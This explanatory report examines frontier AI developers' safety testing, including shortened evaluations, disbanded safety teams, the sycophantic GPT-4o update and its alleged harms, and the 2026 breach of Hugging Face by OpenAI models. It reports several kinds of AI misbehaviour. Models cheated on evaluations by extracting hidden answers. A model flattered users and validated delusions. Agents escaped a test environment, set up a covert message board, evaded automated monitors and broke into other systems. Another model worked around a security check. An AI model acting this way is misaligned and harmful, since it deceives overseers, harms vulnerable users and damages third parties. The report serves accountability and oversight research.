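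- **GPT-4.1.** OpenAI released this model in April without a system card and said it wasn't needed because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". The reply is reasonable if the model had no important new abilities. But OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before its safety report, and that report did call the product a frontier model.
- **Llama 4.** Meta published a model card in April that named the main areas of risk, such as weapons and cyberattacks, but gave almost no test results. The weights were public, so Meta could not have withdrawn the model if a later test had gone badly.
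- **Grok 4.** xAI released this model in July and published a model card about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that it had tested for dangerous abilities before release.

A missing report doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests. Reporting has improved since those releases, though unevenly. By November 2025 Google and xAI were publishing model cards alongside new flagship models. OpenAI's recent system cards sometimes give the dates of outside tests, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is well over 140 pages long. But Anthropic published the separate report it had promised on that model's sabotage risk five days after launch. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, signed a voluntary pledge at the White House. According to NPR, the pledge includes monitoring their systems' abilities and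 working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

### Computing power and staff

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Half a dozen anonymous sources said the team never got close to that amount and that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Jan Leike, who co-led the team, partly supported their account when he resigned, writing publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

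OpenAI never explained how it would count the 20%, so it is hard to say by how much it missed its target. One source said the team didn't know whether to expect the same share each year or most of it in the fourth year. If OpenAI had planned to provide most of it at the end, a small allocation in the first year would not have broken the promise. But OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people after less than a year and reassigned those who remained. Leike also said in his resignation statement that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, thanked Leike, said that safety work had to keep growing as the stakes rose, and promised rigorous testing of models in development.

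OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness group in October 2024, when its leader Miles Brundage left, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Josh Achiam, that team's former leader, resigned in July 2026, and Heidecke's departure became public days later. The Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, lost two heads in its first year and a half. Aleksander Mądry moved to other research in July 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela left the post the following spring for a healthcare project.

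The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among other teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that the two accounts largely agree on the new arrangement but disagree about whether to call it the end of the team. Specialists who work alongside engineers may find problems sooner than a central team would, but outsiders may find it harder to tell who is responsible for the overall judgement.

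Departures of safety researchers are well documented, but they are weak evidence of a cut, because a company can lose a famous researcher and hire five others. Outsiders would need to know how many people work on safety, how much computing power they have, and how quickly the company's other work is growing. A safety team of constant size has less time for each model if the company releases twice as many.

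### Weaker commitments

Companies have also changed their own safety rules, as their published policies show. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If OpenAI follows these conditions, outsiders will at least know when it uses the clause. The main weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met.

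Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards Anthropic had ready, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that a single company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. It replaced the commitment with regular risk reports and public safety goals.

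This reasoning is plausible, but it applies to almost any burdensome precaution that a competitor might not take. The new policy also removes a baseline for recognising shortcuts. Under the old rule, outsiders could have accused Anthropic of breaking its word if it had continued without the required safeguards, whereas now they have to argue about whether its judgement was sound. A company can still stop without a rule that forces it to, as Anthropic did when it paused general releases in November 2026.

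Even a strict rule depends on someone deciding when it applies. After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models may have reached a level at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. OpenAI did not specifically address that point.

### Can faster tests be good enough?

OpenAI defends its shorter tests mainly by saying that automation has made them more efficient. Heidecke said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Developers can also argue that some faults appear only in real use, so they learn more from a gradual release than from another month of laboratory testing. If both arguments are right, the cut in testing time from six months to days may be largely an improvement.

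#### What machines can do quickly

Automation helps with tests that a developer already has. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes how, in late 2024, a member of Anthropic's red team clicked one button to launch a thousand copies of a model, each instructed to hack a simulated target. One copy reported success within minutes. Anthropic said the automated system it compared with its bug bounties in October 2026 beat the human testers in 23 of 24 evaluations within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026). The system was looking for ways around safety classifiers, a task that suits machines because a program can try many variations and quickly check whether each one works.

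Automation also reduces how much people have to read. In METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an AI monitor reviewed 385 runs and flagged 27 as possible cheating. People checked those 27 and confirmed only 14, so the human check was still needed to remove false alarms. The monitor had caught 95% of known cases in earlier tests, which gave METR some reason to trust it on the other 358 runs.

#### Where experts are still needed

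When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later, human judgement made far more difference. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden answers. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. More computing power could have produced more runs, but people would still have had to interpret them.

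Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6, which reached roughly the scores that the company had set as the limit for ruling out an ability to do a junior researcher's work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was proceeding largely "on the basis of vibes". That is a little harsh, since people who use a model every day know things that a benchmark can't measure. But a survey of 16 people at the company that wants to release the model is weak evidence for an important decision.

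Automating tests under a deadline can also weaken them. Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluates it and to analyse the results "under time pressure". The company warned that hurried teams may accept code they don't fully understand. A model with hidden goals could then, in principle, interfere with the test meant to find them, though Anthropic thought the risk was small for Opus 4.6.

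Other work takes time no matter how much computing power a company has. When a model has an ability that no earlier model had, experts have to invent a test for it, which Apollo did not have time to do for Opus 4.6. An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task, such as planning a laboratory procedure, so its speed is limited by how quickly the participants work. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) argues that long projects, models with memory and large groups of agents working together may also have problems that are harder to bring out in a short period.

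The case for automation is therefore strongest for small updates, where the old tests still fit, and weakest for models with new abilities, such as o3, which sources said testers had days to evaluate. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that basic access may be enough for a minor update, while large jumps in ability call for deeper access and more information. A fast test of a new model may still be adequate, but the developer should be able to say which slow tests it completed and which it left out.

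#### What a gradual release can find

A gradual release can find rare faults quickly. If a developer with 10 million daily conversations gives the new model 1% of them, it will handle 100,000 a day. The fault from the previous section, which occurs in one conversation out of 10,000, should then occur about ten times on the first day, though a laboratory test could easily have missed it. The developer can then withdraw the model before it reaches the other 99% of conversations.

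There is evidence for this argument. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, found incidents of misbehaviour by the model, and shared them with METR. METR took this as a reassuring sign that the company would notice something worse. Developers have also limited some releases. OpenAI initially held back some of GPT-4o's audio and visual features, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners.

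But the developer has to notice ten bad conversations among 100,000. Users will probably complain about a rude answer, but they may like a flattering one. The damage also has to be small and reversible, as it is with ten bad recipes. If a model gives someone a working recipe for a biological weapon, the developer can't take it back by withdrawing the model. Nor can the developer recall a model whose weights are public, such as Llama 4.

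Gradual release also protects only against harm that begins with release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model will cause harm earlier, during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test.

#### The comparison with ordinary software

Software engineers once had a similar argument about whether releasing more often causes more failures. DORA, a research programme now at Google, has surveyed software teams for over a decade and usually found that teams which release more often break less, contrary to what many had assumed. It compares how often teams release changes and how quickly a change reaches users with how often changes fail and how long recovery takes. In its 2019 report, the best group released code 208 times as often as the lowest group, and its changes were one-seventh as likely to fail.

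The usual explanation is that fast teams make small changes. An engineer can read a small change, test it automatically, quickly see whether it causes trouble, and reverse it. DORA's 2024 survey linked greater use of AI to less stable software and suggested larger changes as a likely cause, which fits this explanation. The surveys rely on self-reports and show a correlation, so good management may be producing both speed and stability. Still, they are fair evidence that teams can work fast without lowering quality.

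The comparison works quite well for the software around a model, such as filters, monitoring and user accounts, but less well for the model itself. A new round of training can change behaviour in thousands of situations at once, and nobody can read the difference between two sets of weights as an engineer reads ten changed lines of code. DORA also counts only failures that teams notice and have to fix. A model that would help a patient attacker might run for months without such a failure, and its developer would still score very well on DORA's measures.

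AI developers could still copy the method behind the good results by making smaller updates, checking each one automatically and having a tested way to undo it. Releasing large new models more often, with less time for each, copies the method's speed without these practices.

### What nobody publishes

No frontier developer publishes consistent figures over time for how long it tests its models, how many people work on safety or how much computing power they use. The reported testing times of six months for GPT-4 and days for o3 come from sources who may have been counting different things. The dates in system cards are more reliable, but they mostly cover outside testers, who do a small part of the work. miclchen warns that many models had outside tests of undisclosed length, and that a tester who gets access seven days before launch doesn't necessarily spend seven days testing.

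The gaps make it hard to compare companies. Google has only one entry in miclchen's collection, for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, which gives the testing time as "a number of weeks". A company that discloses a three-day testing window can look worse than one that discloses nothing. No comparable series exist for staff or computing power. The best public figure for OpenAI's safety computing is still a promise from 2023, and even the team that was supposed to receive it didn't know how the company would measure it.

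## How did a flawed GPT-4o update pass its safety review in April 2025?

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because it flattered users and endorsed harmful beliefs. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release.

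The other main account is a New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ on how clearly staff had warned about the update.

### What changed in training

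To make an update, OpenAI first trains a base model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, scoring each answer with several reward signals. These measure such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's personality.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, better memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the sycophancy worse in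 some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Changes that are harmless individually can cause problems together. Suppose a user describes a bad business idea, and the model can answer honestly or with flattery. The primary signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the user ratings carry 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. So if two changes each move 20% of the weight toward what users like, the honest answer still wins after either change alone, but the flattering answer wins after both. These numbers are illustrative, as OpenAI has not published its weights.

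The Times reported more bluntly that staff found they had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from that signal alone.

### The review, step by step

Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. The standard tests, which OpenAI calls offline evaluations, covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good, but no test that counted toward the launch decision measured sycophancy.

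The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked how its models answered questions about topics such as suicide and health. It had some tests for deception and for hallucination, which is when a model makes things up, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. Under those rules, even a bad score for sycophancy might not have delayed the update. OpenAI reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products. It didn't say in its account whether it had red-teamed the April update, which it expected to be fairly subtle.

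OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users a new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told the Times.

The trial was a weak check on sycophancy because training had already rewarded the model for pleasing users, and picking the candidate that users liked best selected for the same trait again. The trial could even count harm as success, since the return rate went up if the chatbot encouraged someone's delusions and that person came back every day.

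The review also included what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as it should. Only this step picked up the problem before launch. Some testers reported that the model felt slightly off.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI writes that it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch because the trial users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong call. The company doesn't name the person who decided. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but the Times does not say that he made the final decision. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team.

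By OpenAI's account, the warning was vague. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. It is unclear from that wording whether testers failed to mention sycophancy or nobody had asked them to look for it.

A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The article places this before the launch decision but gives no date. If the order is right, staff had identified the fault by name before the release, and OpenAI's phrase "slightly off" understates what they knew.

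Some retellings go further than the evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team "warned against the release", but the Times article reports only that the team raised a concern and that performance measures took priority. It doesn't report that anyone asked the company to stop the launch.

The software developer Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule its own expert testers. These testers were worried about the model's manner with users, which the other tests barely measured. OpenAI could have asked them what felt off and then tested for it. The company did have some reason to discount their concern, since experts often vaguely dislike a new version and a developer that stopped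 every time would release very little.

### Release and withdrawal

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman announced that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users complained right away. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" to the chatbot, which replied that the idea had potential.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so people had a great many conversations with the flawed model in just a few days.

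OpenAI described the restored version, known internally as GG, as more balanced. It dated from late March and was also sycophantic, though less so than the update it replaced. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

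### Shortcut, blind spot or commercial choice?

OpenAI described the failure as a blind spot in its tests. That is a fair description of the training changes' combined effect, which the company had apparently not foreseen, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the missing sycophancy test. A researcher had identified the risk in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests when it released HH.

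On the present evidence, the missing test was a known gap that OpenAI had been slow to close. It was also a safety shortcut if someone had put it off to save time or money, but neither account shows this. A team with no launch to prepare might have finished the test first, or the work might simply have had low priority.

The launch decision is easier to classify because OpenAI has explained why it made it. The company trusted a measure of what users liked over a warning from its own staff. That measure is only partly commercial, since people also prefer answers that help them. The rate at which users return is closer to a business measure, although OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company tracks it because it shows whether ChatGPT is useful.

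OpenAI's return to GG has received less attention than the launch of HH, but it probably mattered more. HH was in general use for about five days. After its withdrawal, users spent more than three months with a default model that had a weaker version of a fault OpenAI now knew about. OpenAI openly put the model's abilities first, so the decision was more a trade-off than an oversight.

### What OpenAI changed

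In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, such as deception or personality, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its review, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It said it would announce small updates and list their known limitations. These measures address the failure quite well. The commitment to consider blocking a launch on qualitative evidence is the most important and the hardest for outsiders to check, since they don't see the testers' comments.

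OpenAI changed the product more slowly. In August it made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. The company later began searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, and in October it released an update intended to help the model recognise users in distress. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

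The commercial pressure remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The same month, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and OpenAI let customers choose a friendlier personality.

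### The slower harm

People began writing to Altman and other executives in March 2025, a month before the update, about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. They said it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some senior staff to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails alerted the company to the new behaviour.

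OpenAI could not tell how common such conversations were because its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search for psychological distress. Staff had known about this kind of risk for years. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

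Another warning came from a study in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely or unhappy people may use chatbots more.

The findings appeared online in March 2025, the same month as the emails. Safety researchers suggested prompting users to take a break during very long sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea was set aside for months. This comes closer to a safety shortcut than the missing test does, since staff had proposed a specific precaution and the company postponed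 it. However, the recorded objection was to the quality of the evidence, and nobody has said publicly that cost or time caused the delay.

The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters found these cases one by one, so they can't be used to estimate how common such crises are. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively.

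Many of those people would have been ill without ChatGPT, and the estimates don't separate them from people it made worse. OpenAI also took the sample after releasing GPT-5. No comparable figure exists for the spring, when the more flattering versions were in use, so outsiders can't tell how much changing the model helped.

### What plaintiffs allege and what courts have decided

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family, according to the Times. After the suit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. In court that November, it denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more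 than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Both descriptions of the chats could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend help many times and still do harm at other times.

Seven more suits followed on November 6. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers claimed that OpenAI had knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. In a federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that OpenAI "rushed through or ignored" safety protocols before releasing GPT-4o.

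The 2024 tests that OpenAI admits were squeezed for time covered catastrophic risks, so more time would probably not have revealed flattery or its effect on a vulnerable person. The published evidence that staff warned about sycophancy before a release concerns HH, which came almost a year later. The plaintiffs may have better evidence about 2024, but they will need to prove both that the warnings existed and that heeding them would have prevented the harm.

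Plaintiffs have also quoted OpenAI's statements against it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a man who nearly died, quotes its admission that GPT-4o had become overly supportive. OpenAI was describing the April update, so the quotation is weaker evidence in cases about other versions.

The known court rulings are about procedure. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), a judge found 12 cases, including Raine's, complex and suitable for joint handling, and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the move and the Raine family's side opposed it. In the Soelberg case, a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the suit because of a similar state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Neither judge decided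 whether GPT-4o was defective, whether OpenAI had tested it adequately or whether it caused a death.

By July 2026 there were about two dozen suits over self-harm and similar injuries, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the team of lawyers who will lead the coordinated cases for the plaintiffs (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*).

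Eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, filed their own suits on October 14, and Florida had sued in June. The eight accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims and rushing from one model to the next with too little testing, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also describe sycophancy as a way to make users dependent. No court has yet ruled on these allegations either.

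### How long detection took

OpenAI recognised the flattery in HH quickly because hundreds of millions of people could see it and many found it ridiculous. The company took much longer to recognise the harm to people who believed the chatbot.

| Stretch of the lag | Flattery in the April update | Harm to vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse to first exposure | Unknown, as OpenAI has not published the dates of its trial | None, as people were already using GPT-4o without a sycophancy test or monitoring for distress |
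| Exposure to first harm | Probably hours after the rollout began | Less than three months, if the updates of early 2025 were responsible |
| Harm to recognition | About three days | About three months, from the emails in March to an internal safety presentation in June |
| Recognition to traced cause | Five days, from April 27 to the account of May 2 | Unfinished after about 18 months |

The table's three months is a cautious estimate. Executives noticed something odd in March, but Heidecke's June presentation is the first dated evidence that a safety team was working on protection for vulnerable users. A safer default model came two months later.

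The cause of the wider harm is still disputed, partly because OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death and partly because it holds the important records. If the plaintiffs obtain its internal messages, they could learn when staff opened the Slack channel on sycophancy and whether anyone there asked to delay the launch.

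## Which warnings were missed before OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the breach, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. In the seven weeks before the breach, people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble at least three times.

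Most of what is known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself, chiefly from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report released the same day, August 26. METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis that day, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

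### Who knew what

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by May 26, models in testing had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed. The team also saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for one another. OpenAI has not said whom the team told.

On June 27 a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the company's network, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. This is the hardest decision to explain, because the tool had worked and the staff had found the cause. OpenAI has not published their reasons. Perhaps hacking didn't look alarming during a test of hacking ability,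 or perhaps staff had got used to small breaches of the rules.

A week later the agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal service, and on July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team closed the weakness it knew about, rebuilt the service and let the evaluations resume. On-call staff had traced an alert to the agents' message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen the board in May, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, but by July 8 the agents had made a new one.

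The breach ran from July 11 to 13, mostly over a weekend, and OpenAI did not notice it. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then disclosed it on July 16. Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI system but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 17, while still running the evaluation, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

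Odd activity in its own network finally alerted OpenAI on July 19. The agents had turned to that network after July 13 and had already gained administrator access to a research cluster. Staff began stopping the evaluation runs that day, connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and told the public on July 21. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach only because its models went on to break into OpenAI's own systems. If they had stopped on July 13, Hugging Face might well have worked out the source first.

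In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the July 19 alert, but the statement did not mention the warnings of May, June and early July. On August 26, OpenAI conceded in a technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in the accompanying post.

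### What acting on the warnings would have cost

OpenAI has not estimated what it would have had to give up to act on each warning, so the last column of the table is an inference from what the company was doing at the time.

| Warning | Timing | What OpenAI could have done | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team sees internet access and message board | 46 days before the breach | Tell the security team and pause the runs until the gap was closed | Some staff time and a delay to research |
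| Alert of June 27 | 14 days before | Stop the evaluation | Computing power spent on unfinished runs, and a later rerun |
| Security incident of July 5 | 6 days before | Keep evaluations off until someone had read the agents' records | Probably a few days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure of July 16 | 5 days after the breach began | Pause the evaluation and search its records for contact with Hugging Face | Hours or days of staff time |

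These costs look small compared with those that followed the breach. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who estimated that the computing power for the investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million, though none of them could know the real total.

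Stopping the test could be justified even if the staff on call in June thought a disaster unlikely. They did not know what would happen in July, and most alerts lead to nothing. But suppose, using invented amounts, that stopping the test would have wasted $100,000 and that a serious breach would cost $10 million. Stopping is then worthwhile if more than one such alert in a hundred would otherwise end in a breach. The chance was probably higher than that for an alert that responders had already traced to agents moving through the company's network.

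Whoever stopped the evaluation would also have had to explain the lost time to colleagues the next morning, while much of the damage from letting it run fell on another company.

### Why so little monitoring covered the test

Before the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to check models' written reasoning for misbehaviour. It ran them on many of its large training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the breach.

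OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered its "highest-risk workloads", in which a capable model can also have access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A hacking test in a closed environment involved a capable model but, in theory, very little access. Setting priorities this way is sensible if monitoring is expensive.

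However, the ranking was only as reliable as the test environment. After models reached the internet in May, a test of their hacking ability should have ranked near the top, but the people who could have moved it there may never have learned what the internal team saw.

OpenAI also switched off the safeguards that make its public models refuse to hack. It had a good reason, since a model that refuses would score low however skilled it was. That reason does not apply to the monitors, because a monitor that reads the record and alerts a person if something looks wrong does not affect the score unless that person stops the test.

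Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that closely monitoring agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". Delangue's company was the victim, but outside analysis partly supports his criticism. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and Redwood Research found the agents evaded automated checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans. A person reading the transcripts would therefore have had a fair chance of noticing.

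The research model's training records contained another warning, which OpenAI found only when it later reviewed them. In one run that contributed to the model, unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the limits of the environment had both become more common as training went on. The training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. The warning was missed rather than ignored, because nobody had measured these trends before the review.

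#### The employees' emails

Time pressure may also have limited monitoring. Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published in September 2026. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no security measures as a result.

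Reporters saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection. But the article does not give their dates or specify whether the employees had this evaluation in mind. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security.

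### The price of watching more closely

In August OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI reviewers, which examine the work from start to finish. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% extra computing power, though the amount varies considerably by type of work.

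That is 20% of the computing used for the monitored activity, which is much less than 20% of OpenAI's total computing. Monitoring an evaluation that uses $1 million of computing costs about $200,000. By the experts' estimate, the money OpenAI spent on computing for the investigation would have paid for monitoring $20 million to $75 million of such work. A company that ran far more than that between serious incidents could still have saved money by not monitoring, at least if it ignored the damage to others and the weeks of lost training.

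The monitoring also takes time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, the on-call teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Some of these pauses will prove unnecessary.

The August rule may matter more than the extra computing power. On June 27 staff had a correct alert, knew its cause and let the test continue. If the system had ranked the alert as serious enough, the rule would have required staff to show that it was false, which they could not have done.

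OpenAI's replay of the July incident doesn't show how much its monitors at the time would have caught, because the company had first used its investigation to make them better at catching this type of behaviour. Forlini also reports that OpenAI described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had separately found that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the breach, might have critical hacking abilities.

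### An earlier failure in internal use

On July 20, the day its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model that had posted results to GitHub. OpenAI's tests had missed this kind of failure. In another case, the model deliberately worked around a security check while trying to get other systems' private solutions to a problem.

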